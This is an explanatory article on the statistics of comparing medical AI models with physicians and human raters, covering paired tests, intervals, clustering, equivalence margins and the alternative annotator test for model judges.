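Choosing among the paired tests involves a trade-off between false positives and power. Fagerland and colleagues calculated false-positive rates for sets of 10 to 100 pairs. Averaged over all scenarios, the rates were 2.0% for the exact McNemar test, 3.5% for the mid-p version and 4.3% for the chi-squared version without correction. The rate for the uncorrected chi-squared version exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%.

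The corrected chi-squared version, which produced the published p = 0.015, averaged only 1.9%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it approximates the exact test and is just as conservative, but lacks the exact test's guarantee. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of statistics for medical AI, describes the mid-p version they prefer as a frequent choice for small and moderate samples.

In their power calculations, the exact test needed about 67 pairs for 50% power and 81 for 60% when the true gap was 15 percentage points, close to o1's average lead over the two doctors at triage. The mid-p test needed 57 and 71 pairs for the same power levels. A study of 76 patients could therefore easily miss a gap of roughly this size with either test.

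Arawjo's simulations, on artificial data and on real benchmark results, gave these rates for right-or-wrong answers:

| Test | False positives, artificial | Power, artificial | False positives, real | Power, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 1.0% | 28.4% | 1.7% | 29.0% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 1.9% | 33.2% | 3.2% | 33.5% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7% | 35.4% | 3.8% | 34.5% |
| Paired t-test | 2.8% | 36.9% | 4.2% | 35.9% |

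The paired t-test had the most power of these four tests and kept its average false-positive rate below 5%, although scores of 0 and 1 are far from normally distributed. Its measured rate reached 9.0% in the worst single combination, but even the exact test, whose true rate can't exceed 5%, reached 6.3% by chance.

Arawjo still recommends the mid-p test over the slightly more powerful signed-rank test, for two practical reasons. The signed-rank test isn't meant for right-or-wrong data, which might worry readers. It also disagrees with the confidence interval that Arawjo's software reports alongside it about three times as often as the mid-p test does.

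Arawjo disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about which interval to use. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose answers were usually positively correlated, and compared several intervals for the difference in their success rates. With few questions, only the Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about as often as intended. The other intervals were based on the normal curve and on the bootstrap, which are weak comparisons in small samples.

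Arawjo added a stronger competitor, a simple correction by Bonett and Price. It adds 1 to each of the two discordant counts and 2 to the number of items, and then applies the normal formula:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (N + 2)]

where p₁ = (b + 1)/(N + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(N + 2). For the 70 journal cases, p₁ is 15/72 and p₂ is 4/72, which gives an interval from 4 to 27 percentage points in favour of o1-preview. The added counts keep the interval from shrinking to nothing when the two sides never disagree.

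In Arawjo's artificial data, the two intervals compared as follows:

| | Bonett-Price | Bowyer's paired Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the true difference | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Same, in the worst combination | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Power | 20.4% | 24.4% |
| Average width (percentage points) | 26.1 | 26.7 |

Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to the Bayesian interval because it has a better worst case, gives fewer false positives and is much faster to calculate. The better worst case is a weak reason, since the 2.7-point gap could be noise with 300 runs per combination. How much the fewer false positives matter depends on priorities, because both methods' false-positive rates stay well below 5% and the Bayesian interval detects more real differences.

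The Bayesian method also gets worse beyond about 125 items, which is a more serious objection. The fault is probably in the computation, not the Bayesian approach. The method draws 10,000 guesses at the true success rates and their correlation, then weights each by how well it fits the data. As the data grow, fewer guesses fit, so the interval depends on a handful of them. More guesses or a better sampling method should fix this. For a few dozen items, either interval is reasonable, but readers can check Bonett-Price by hand.

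### Two doctors as the human baseline

Because the unit of analysis is the patient, all these results apply only to the two doctors who formed the emergency-room baseline. Both specialize in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. The hundreds of physicians that Brodeur and colleagues mention as a baseline took part in the article's other experiments.

A comparison of o1 with doctors in general would use the doctor as the unit of analysis. At triage, the two doctors were right about 42 and 38 patients, which gives a mean of 40 and a standard error of 2. A t-test on two doctors has one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about 15 to 65 patients (19% to 86%). The p-value is 0.11 and o1's total of 51 is well inside the interval, although o1 beat both doctors. With the same average, the result would have been significant only if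 the two doctors' totals had been less than two patients apart.

This interval is wide because two doctors provide almost no information about how much doctors vary. At admission, one doctor diagnosed seven more patients correctly than the other, while o1 diagnosed only two more than the better doctor. A third doctor could plausibly have beaten o1 at that stage.

### Two graders and three stages

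The two graders gave identical scores to 496 of 911 answers, or 54%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.51. An ordinary kappa would be lower with so few exact matches, so this is almost certainly a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The graders settled their disagreements by discussion, so the analysis uses one agreed score per answer.

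Scores of 4 and 5 both count as a success, so a disagreement between them doesn't affect the result, but one between 3 and 4 does. The 54% doesn't show how many disagreements crossed that cutoff. A few would be enough to matter in a close comparison. If o1 alone was right about 13 triage patients and physician 1 alone about four, the exact p-value is 0.049. Marking one of o1's 13 answers down from 4 to 3 would raise it to 0.077.

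The graders had also decided each patient's final diagnosis. If they got one wrong, the error would count against whoever had found the true diagnosis, and no test on these scores could detect it.

To hide who had written each list, the researchers extracted the names of the diagnoses, had a language model spell out abbreviations, and put everything into one format. Brodeur and colleagues consider the blinding successful because the graders usually answered "can't tell" when asked to guess the source. One grader did so for 83.6% of answers and identified the source correctly for 15.2%. Both figures seem to be shares of all answers, in which case this grader was right in more than nine out of ten guesses. The other grader guessed much less often and was right slightly more than half the time. The blinding therefore worked for most answers, but the first grader seems to have recognised the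 source of some.

Each contestant diagnosed the same 76 patients at three stages, so the 228 answers are not independent. A simple way to compare two contestants overall is to count how many of the three stages each got right for each patient, subtract one count from the other, and run a paired t-test on the 76 differences.

Testing each stage separately also avoids counting a patient three times, but it produces six comparisons between o1 and a physician. A Bonferroni correction for these lowers the significance cut-off from 0.05 to 0.0083. With the exact test, o1's triage lead over physician 1 would then be significant only if that physician was never right when o1 was wrong.

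The stages also differ in more than the amount of information. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) report that the records from the later stages included the treating doctors' reasoning and, at admission, their assessment and plan. By admission, o1 and the two physicians could all read what another doctor thought was wrong with the patient. This may partly explain why o1's lead over physician 1 shrank from nine patients to two.

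### Second opinions and emergency care

In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the article but called its press release too optimistic for stating that the model outperformed doctors in emergency-room decisions. The doctors in the study wrote second opinions from records and did not treat anyone. Xing noted that all 76 patients came from one elite hospital. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who leads a project to build a different medical AI model, called the evaluation exemplary but said it used only text, without scans or a patient to examine.

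Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge much of this, describing the emergency-room experiment as a proof of concept. They note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, where the patient should go next and what to do immediately. They call for prospective trials in real care. If such a trial randomly assigned patients to doctors with or without the model's second opinion, each patient would be in only one group, and Fisher's test would suit a yes-or-no outcome.

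## Scores on five and six patient cases, and how few items limit a result

Two other experiments in the same article used only five and six cases, even fewer than the small sample of 76 emergency patients. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview written patient cases that physicians had answered in earlier studies, and compared its scores with the physicians'. A third experiment used 20 cases, each in four parts.

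| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview's answers | Physicians without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management (what to do next) | 5 | 15 | 197 answers by 46 physicians | o1-preview ahead by 48.4 points out of 100 (38.3 to 58.5) |
| Diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 119 answers by 25 physicians | o1-preview ahead by 20.2 points out of 100 (−0.4 to 40.9), p = 0.055 |
| Written reasoning | 20, in four parts | 80 | 80 answers by senior physicians | 78 perfect scores against 28 |

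The physicians' scores in the first two rows come from two randomised trials of whether GPT-4 helps physicians. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on the management cases, and *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 on the diagnostic cases. Half of the physicians in each trial could use GPT-4. Both trials had few cases because each physician had one hour, and nobody in pilot tests finished more than five management cases or six diagnostic cases in that time.

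### A lead that may differ from case to case

Brodeur and colleagues analysed both experiments with a mixed-effects model, which the 2024 version of the article describes in full:

score = average + group effect + case effect + participant effect + leftover

The group effect is fixed, and each case and participant has a random intercept, which shifts scores up or down by a constant amount. A hard case lowers everyone's score on it, and a thorough physician scores higher on every case. Many physicians ran out of time and skipped some cases, and the case effect keeps the comparison fair when this happens.

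For each case, the analysis shifts every group's scores by the same amount, so it assumes that o1-preview's true lead is the same on every case. But the lead could be 70 points on one case and 20 on another, and five different cases would then give a different average lead.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, work out the consequences for designs like this one, where each participant belongs to one group and all groups answer the same items. The difficulty of the cases cancels out, but variation in the lead does not. Leaving aside variation between o1-preview's own answers, the variance of the average lead has three parts, as it did with items and raters:

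lead variance/cases + physician variance/physicians + leftover variance/(cases × physicians)

The published p-values suggest that the first term is missing. On the diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 18.6 points higher than the physicians who had GPT-4 (interval −2.0 to 39.3, p = 0.076). That interval and p-value fit a t distribution with dozens of degrees of freedom. An analysis with the six cases as the unit would have only five degrees of freedom, and the same interval would give p = 0.068. The published intervals therefore describe how other participants would do on the same cases.

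### More physicians or more cases

Suppose the lead varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, physicians differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10, and the leftover noise has a standard deviation of 12. The standard error of the average lead, in points, is then:

| | 10 physicians | 50 physicians | 500 physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 9.6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 20 cases | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
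| 50 cases | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

With five cases, the standard error can't fall below 20/√5 = 8.9, however many physicians take part. Ten physicians who each answer 20 cases give a more precise result than 500 who each answer the same five.

For the same reason, adding participants raises power only up to a limit. Judd and colleagues plot power for a related design with 8 or 32 items and up to 4,096 participants, and each curve levels off. The limit depends on the size of the effect, the number of items and how much the items vary. In the example above, with five cases and unlimited physicians, a true lead of 10 points would be significant in only about 14% of studies.

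### Why five cases can be enough

A true lead of 48 points would be significant in about 98% of such studies. A paired t-test on five leads has four degrees of freedom, so the average lead must be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant. An average of 48.4 points is significant if the five leads have a standard deviation below 39 points.

A larger spread than that is hard to believe, because it would take something like a tie on two cases and an 80-point lead on the other three. Scores for physicians without GPT-4 had a standard deviation of only 15.5 points across all their answers, and the middle half of o1-preview's scores lay between 79 and 91. If the leads had a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval would run from about 24 to 73, which is much wider than the published interval but still far from zero.

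The result on the six diagnostic cases is less clear. A lead of 20.2 points would be significant in a case-level test only if the leads on the six cases had a standard deviation below about 19. That is possible, but the standard deviation is unknown.

With five cases, significance also depends on the t-test's assumption of normality. A two-sided sign test, which doesn't assume normality, can't reach 0.05, because even five wins out of five give p = 2/32 = 0.0625. The exact McNemar test has the same limit with five right-or-wrong items. Both tests can reach significance with six items, since six wins out of six give p = 0.031.

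A clear lead can have causes other than better medical answers. In the management trial, graders scored the physicians' and GPT-4's answers together, without knowing which was which. Two other physicians later graded o1-preview's answers. If they were ten points more generous, o1-preview's lead would be ten points larger on every case. The scoring scheme also gave credit for good suggestions without deducting points for bad ones, and Goh and colleagues (2025) found that longer answers tended to score higher. These problems could explain some of the 48-point lead, but probably not all of it.

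### From one answer per case to three

Brodeur and colleagues (2024) collected one answer from o1-preview for each management case and reported a lead of 49.0 points, with an interval from 31.7 to 66.3. The published article used three answers per case and reported a lead of 48.4 points, with an interval from 38.3 to 58.5. The interval narrowed from 17.3 points on each side to 10.1, although the five cases were the same.

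The ratio of those two numbers is 1.71, close to √3 = 1.73. This is what we would expect if the analysis gave each run of o1-preview its own participant effect, so that three runs counted as three participants. The half-width of an interval would then be roughly proportional to √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of runs or physicians on the two sides. With the scale set from the first row, the formula gives:

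| Management cases | Reported half-width | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One o1-preview run against 46 physicians | 17.3 | (sets the scale) |
| One o1-preview run against five GPT-4 runs | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| Three o1-preview runs against 46 physicians | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Three o1-preview runs against five GPT-4 runs | 12.4 | 12.5 |

The 2024 version describes GPT-4's repeated runs as nested under a single individual. This should limit how much extra runs can narrow an interval, but the interval widths show no such limit.

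o1-preview had only one run on the diagnostic cases, which affects the p-value of 0.055 more than the number of cases does. Two more runs on the same cases with similar scores would have narrowed the interval to roughly 8 to 33 points and lowered the p-value to about 0.001. GPT-4, which had three runs in the original trial, had a smaller lead of 16 points over the physicians without AI, but that lead was significant (2 to 30, p = 0.03).

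The published interval doesn't quite answer either of two questions researchers might have. To learn whether o1-preview outscores physicians like these on these five cases, they should estimate how much its own runs vary instead of assuming that the runs vary as much as physicians do. By the formula above, the 46 physicians add only about 2.5 points of uncertainty on each side. To learn about management cases in general, researchers need to account for how much the lead varies from case to case.

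### What repeated answers can reduce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates variation between a model's answers to the same question from variation between questions. With K answers to each of N questions, the variance of the average score is

question variance/N + answer variance/(N × K)

Increasing K reduces only the second term.

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether to accept 30 medical abstracts, each paired with 30 university names. The researchers repeated every combination 250 times, for a total of 225,000 decisions. When these were treated as independent, GPT-3.5 showed a small preference for top universities over middling ones (p < 0.001). The preference was no longer significant in a mixed-effects model with random effects for abstract and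 university (p = 0.27).

The correlation between repeated answers was 0.69. The design effect for 250 answers is therefore 1 + 249 × 0.69 = 173, and the effective sample size for each combination is 250/173, or 1.45. Even unlimited repeats could not raise it above 1/0.69, which also rounds to 1.45.

The original researchers had suggested that repeated answers might count as independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness. That is reasonable if the question is about one abstract with one university name, since each answer is a new draw. But a claim about bias in general has to hold for other abstracts and universities, and repeating the same prompts doesn't test those.

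Repeating each question is still often worthwhile. When two language models answer the same questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that variation between a model's answers to the same question is usually the larger part of the noise in the difference between their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired comparison of two typical models with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 8 points for significance. Averaging many answers per problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

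This doesn't contradict the result of Gallo and colleagues. Pairing removes the difficulty that two similar models share, while the correlation of 0.69 includes differences in how acceptable the abstracts were. A physician and a language model are probably less alike than two language models, so the gap between their scores may vary more from case to case. Researchers can usually average repeated answers only for the AI, because people can't forget a case and answer it afresh.

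### Eighty answers from 20 cases

Each of the 20 reasoning cases has four stages, from the patient's first complaint to the test results, and physicians wrote an answer at each stage. Graders scored how well each answer documented its reasoning, on a 10-point scale. o1-preview got a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers and the senior physicians on 28 of 80. Brodeur and colleagues compared these results with McNemar's test and report p below 0.0001.

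McNemar's test accounts for the pairing, but it also assumes that the 80 pairs are independent. The physicians' answers come from an earlier study of GPT-4. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that each physician in that study worked through only one case. Each physician's four answers therefore concern the same patient, and a physician who writes brief notes could miss a perfect score on all four. If the correlation between the four differences were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 80 pairs would provide only as much information as 32 independent pairs.

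A sign test can show whether o1-preview's lead is still significant when the unit is the case. For each case, the test compares how many of the four answers were perfect on each side. The article doesn't give these counts, but the least favorable split for o1-preview can be worked out from the totals. The physicians' 28 perfect answers could fill at most seven cases. If o1-preview's two imperfect answers both fell among those seven, in different cases, the physicians would win two cases, tie five and lose 13. A split of 13 to 2 gives p = 0.007. The lead is therefore significant however the perfect scores were distributed, although the published p-value may greatly overstate the evidence.

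These 20 cases also support a broader conclusion than the five management cases do, even though fewer physicians answered them. Almost every case had a different senior physician, so the 20 differences reflect variation between physicians as well as between cases.

However, the cut-off makes the gap look larger because it counts a score of 9 out of 10 as a failure. In the earlier study, the median score was 9 for senior physicians and 10 for GPT-4.

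Many benchmarks have nested items like these. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on school maths problems made by changing the details in a template. The standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time in the first design and 51% in the second.

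Resampling whole templates raised the second figure to 85%. The same approach produced intervals that contained the true score only 53% of the time on programming tasks from two software projects. With a single project it never worked, because one project can't show how much projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating that variation from earlier results. Bowyer and colleagues also found that standard intervals fail on small sets of clustered questions, even when corrected for clustering.

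In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is the one between differences within a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured it for pairs of language models on a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The median correlation was 0.001, which gave a design effect of nearly 2 because the clusters were so large. For one pair of models the design effect was 31.5, because the gap between them came mostly from particular subjects.

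### "Comparably" and equivalence tests

On the six diagnostic cases, Brodeur and colleagues write that o1-preview "performed comparably to GPT-4". o1-preview scored 4.4 points higher, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7 and p = 0.7, so it could be anywhere from 19 points worse than GPT-4 to almost 28 points better. In the same sentence, they also describe its performance as comparable to that of both groups of physicians, including the group it led by 20.2 points. The published analysis of these six cases supports neither this description nor the claim in the article's abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments.

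A claim of parity needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, they are:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −5 or lower.
2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of +5 or higher.

If both p-values are below 0.05, researchers can conclude that the difference is within 5 points of zero. The larger p-value is the p-value for the whole procedure. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points gives the same answer. The level is 90% because each test uses 5% in one tail.

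For o1-preview and GPT-4, the standard error is about 23.35/1.96 = 11.9. The first test gives (4.4 + 5)/11.9 = 0.79 and p = 0.21. The second gives (4.4 − 5)/11.9 = −0.05 and p = 0.48. The result is 0.48, nowhere near equivalence. The same calculation for three other comparisons, using the normal curve, gives:

| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | p with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and GPT-4, diagnosis | 4.4 | −15.2 to 24.0 | 0.48 |
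| o1-preview and physicians without AI, diagnosis | 20.2 | 2.9 to 37.5 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 alone and physicians with GPT-4, management | 0.9 | −5.9 to 7.7 | 0.16 |
| Physicians with and without GPT-4, diagnosis | 2 | −3 to 7 | 0.16 |

None of the four comparisons passes. The second is inconclusive because it shows neither a significant difference in the usual two-sided test nor equivalence. Goh and colleagues (2025) also use "comparably" for the third, with better reason, since the interval at least rules out differences much above 8 points on these cases.

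o1-preview and GPT-4 would count as equivalent only with a margin of just over 24 points, which is more than o1-preview's lead over the physicians. Even an observed difference of exactly zero would have failed with the 5-point margin. Passing would take a standard error of 3.0 or less, about a quarter of the actual one, and so roughly 15 times as much data. In a test with the six cases as the unit, the differences between the two models would need a standard deviation below about 6 points.

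The margin should reflect how large a difference would matter in practice, and the 5 points here are only an illustration. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and compares two samples from the same model, which shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

The conclusion from the last row of the table depends on the margin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says that this comparison is not evidence of equivalence, because the interval is compatible with a modest benefit from GPT-4. But Goh and colleagues (2024) had planned their trial to detect a difference of 8 points. If they had also set 8 points in advance as the smallest difference that mattered, the 90% interval would have been within the margin, and they could have claimed equivalence for similar physicians on these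 six cases.

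## A test for replacing human annotators, and the limits of few raters

Expert graders are scarce, so many researchers have a language model score answers instead. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for deciding when this is justified. They recommend at least three annotators (raters who label data) and 50 to 100 items. If the model passes, they say, researchers can confidently use its labels for the remaining items.

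The test doesn't need known right answers. It takes the group of raters as the standard and checks whether the model agrees with the group about as well as a member does:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, measure how well the model agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater does. For categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For grades, it is the typical distance from their grades.
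2. Record a difference d for the item: +1 if the left-out rater agrees better, −1 if the model does, and 0 for a tie.
3. Run a one-sided paired t-test of whether the mean of d is below a margin ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for the number of raters.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters for whom the corrected test is significant. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

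A win means only that the data rule out a lead of ε or more for the rater, not that the model did better. The test is therefore a non-inferiority test, one of the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The t-test needs at least 30 items per rater. For smaller sets, they advise using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

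### Three raters and fifty answers

Suppose raters A, B and C and a model each mark the same 50 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Then d differs from zero in only two situations. If all three raters agree and the model gives the other label, d is +1 for each rater. If one rater disagrees with the other two and the model agrees with those two, d is −1 for the dissenter and 0 for the others.

Every other case is a tie, even when the model matches the lone dissenter. If the test leaves out the dissenter, neither the dissenter nor the model matches either remaining rater. If it leaves out one of the other two raters, that rater and the model each match one of the remaining raters.

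Suppose the model contradicts all three raters on three answers. It also sides with the majority against A twice, against B four times and against C six times. With ε = 0.1, the results are:

| Left-out rater | Rater agrees better | Model agrees better | Ties | Mean d | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 45 | 0.02 | −1.77 | 0.041 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 43 | −0.02 | −2.25 | 0.015 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 41 | −0.06 | −2.67 | 0.005 |

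For rater B, the standard deviation of the 50 differences is 0.377, so the standard error is 0.377/√50 = 0.0534 and t = (−0.02 − 0.1)/0.0534 = −2.25.

The correction is the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows for dependence between the tests. With three raters, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.009, the next with 0.018 and the largest with 0.027. Only the results for C and B meet their thresholds, so the winning rate is 2/3 and the model passes.

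With ε = 0.05 or 0, the model would have beaten nobody. With ε = 0.2, it would have beaten all three.

### How much depends on the margin

The margin ε mattered just as much in the experiments by Calderon and colleagues. The four models in this analysis failed on every dataset but one when ε was below 0.05, and passed on almost all of them when it was above 0.3.

Calderon and colleagues reply that any value of ε can be valid if researchers justify it by the cost of the raters, their expertise and the harm that labelling mistakes would do. They also advise a smaller ε when raters disagree a lot. But under their rule of thumb, ε is largest, and so most lenient, when the model replaces experts. High costs may justify accepting a somewhat worse rater, but in medicine, for example, the harm from mistakes may be a better basis for choosing ε. As with any equivalence margin, researchers should fix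 ε in advance, and they could also report the winning rate at ε = 0.

### Ties and yes-or-no indicators

Each d is the difference between two yes-or-no indicators. One records whether the rater agreed with the group at least as well as the model did, and the other whether the model agreed with the group at least as well as the rater did. The indicators record who came closer but not by how much, so a grade that is far off counts the same as one that is slightly off.

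They also produce many ties, which help a model that has learned nothing. In one of the datasets, experts graded whether summaries were consistent with their source, and the majority grade was 5 for 89% of the summaries. Suppose a model ignores the summaries and always answers 5 on 100 such items. Even if it ties on 89 and loses to every rater on the other 11, the mean of d is only 0.11. With ε = 0.2, t is −2.86 and p is 0.003 for each rater, so the model beats all three.

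Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest weighting each item by the inverse frequency of its majority grade. The example has four different grades, so each gets a quarter of the total weight. The mean of d rises to 0.75 and the model fails the test. The estimate also becomes less precise, because a few items with rare grades now have most of the weight. By the paper's formula, the effective sample size falls from 100 to about 14.

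Ties also make the t-test less reliable. In the 50-answer example, the test estimates the spread from only five to nine nonzero differences per rater. The Bonett-Price correction for paired right-or-wrong data raises B's p-value from 0.015 to 0.019, just above the threshold of 0.018. The model then beats only rater C, so it fails.

The signed-rank test is a poor fallback for fewer than 30 items. The usual way to include a margin ε is to subtract it from every difference, which turns each tie into a small negative number that counts in the model's favour. The test uses only ranks, so any ε between 0 and 0.5 gives the same result. If the model ties on 17 of 20 items and loses on the other three, the one-sided p-value in its favour is 0.03 even with ε = 0.01, although the rater leads by 0.15. A Bonett-Price interval would be safer.

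### Three raters as a sample of raters

The t-tests treat the items as a sample, but not the raters. Beating two of three raters is therefore weak evidence about other raters, even with thousands of items. Suppose the model would beat only a third of the people the researchers might have recruited. It would still have a 7/27 chance, or 26%, of beating at least two of three recruits. With 13 recruits, the chance of a winning rate above one half is still 10%.

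Beating all three raters isn't conclusive either. If the model would beat exactly half of all possible raters, it would beat three out of three with probability 1/8. It takes five wins out of five to bring that probability below 0.05. (These calculations ignore the fact that each rater also helps set the standard for the others.)

Calderon and colleagues set three raters as the minimum and say that more are better. With only two, each rater could be compared only with the other, not with a consensus. They also warn that researchers could make a model look good by recruiting weak raters, and they ask researchers to report how well their raters agree and to publish the labels.

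Many raters with few items each cause the opposite problem. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied the test to 288 raters who had judged ten pairs each. Each rater's test had so little power that the winning rate was uninformative. The study instead reported the average advantage probability, a second measure that Calderon and colleagues propose for comparing models. It is the share of items on which the model agrees with the group at least as well as the left-out rater does, averaged over raters. Ties count as successes, so the value can be high even when the model has no advantage. In the 50-answer example it is 0.94, and it averages 0.92 when the raters are instead scored against the model.

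When correct answers are available, the procedure can also test whether a model outperforms people, with ε set to 0. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 70 on an exam while three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60, but its winning rate is at most 1/3. The winning rate is a useful check on any small human baseline because one weak participant can greatly lower the average.

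### When the raters are wrong

If the raters and the model make the same mistake, the test counts the item as a tie. For example, three doctors might share an outdated belief that the model also learned from its training data, and no test of agreement could detect the error.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) examined such errors in simulations where the right labels were known. When the raters and the model tended towards the same wrong label, the alternative annotator test accepted only 1% of models that were more likely than the raters to choose a wrong label. Shared errors therefore didn't stop the test from rejecting worse raters, but the test can't show how often the raters and the model are all wrong.

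With 200 items and ε = 0.1, the test accepted 18% of the noisier models when only the raters had this bias. Some of these acceptances are defensible, because the bias makes raters less accurate than unbiased raters with the same noise level. A noisy label without the bias is sometimes right by luck. With noise levels of 0.4 for the raters and 0.5 for the model, the model would be right about 70% of the time and the raters about 68%.

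Omar and colleagues, including all three researchers who devised the original test, propose a successor that doesn't require the same people to label many items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the agreement changes. By default, the model passes if the data rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. In the simulations, the new test accepted 2% of the noisier models under either kind of bias.

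They also checked the new test against known answers on a set of simple photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports using agreement as a stand-in for accuracy when people are right 94% of the time, as they were here, but it is weak evidence for doing so on tasks where experts often make the same mistake.

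### How often models pass

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets with between three and 50 raters. The tasks ranged from labelling restaurant reviews to describing skin lesions. With plain prompts and the full datasets, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. No model passed on comparing chatbot conversations or grading summaries. In samples of three raters and 100 items, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate on summaries from 0 to 0.77.

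Those samples are the recommended size, yet winning rates were often much lower than on the full data. GPT-4o's rate fell from 0.50 to 0.17 for naming the relation between two words, and from 0.69 to 0.27 for rating the quality of prompts. In a separate analysis of each dataset's best model, the models that passed mostly needed fewer than 100 items with ε = 0.2, and typically 100 to 150 with ε = 0.1. A model that fails with 50 items may therefore do so only because the test has low power.

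Omar and colleagues ran their own test with 18 models, many of them newer, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each model could use its best prompting method. The second figure is probably too high, because a model had up to five chances to pass.

On data that suited both tests, they disagreed in 26 of 94 cases, compared with about 47 expected by chance. The new test accepted nine models for detecting irony, where the old one accepted none, but only four for judging the safety of conversations, where the old one accepted nine. These datasets have no known answers, so nobody knows which verdicts were right.

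### Four graders and three clinicians

Having few raters also limits ordinary comparisons between AI and people. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations on simulated cases without knowing who had conducted them. In 107 of 115 pairs, a rater scored the AI's consultation higher than the human's on the same case. The researchers report a sign test with p below 10⁻²⁰.

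That test treats the 115 pairs as independent, although they come from only four raters. No single rater produced the result, however. Each of the four preferred the AI, by 0.64 to 2.34 points, and when the researchers left out each rater in turn, the average lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points.

But leaving out one of four raters doesn't show what a fifth would think. If each rater counts as one observation, and all four prefer the AI, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/16 = 0.125. A t-test on the four raters' average differences would give a p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, judging from the published ranges. The AI's lead is probably real for raters like these, but the evidence is far weaker than a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ suggests.

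Averaging more raters helps if their disagreement is random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated AI responses, and only about 27% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between the responses. If r is that share for one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.27, three raters give a reliability of 0.52, and it takes 11 to reach 0.80. For how well responses respected professional boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, r was only 0.087, and reaching 0.80 would take 42 raters.

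However, the experts' disagreement was systematic. They held different views on what an AI should do for someone in distress, and they disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. A larger panel would give a more precise average of those views, but it wouldn't settle which view should be the standard.

### Why high agreement doesn't make a judge safe

A model can rate thousands of answers when human raters are scarce, but its ratings are not necessarily more reliable than theirs. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters differed less from one another in strictness than human raters did. But with two writing tasks and two raters, the reliability of the scores was 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for human raters.

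Researchers usually have people grade a small subset of the items, report high agreement with the model judge, and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores for every item. Arawjo shows that this can produce many false positives.

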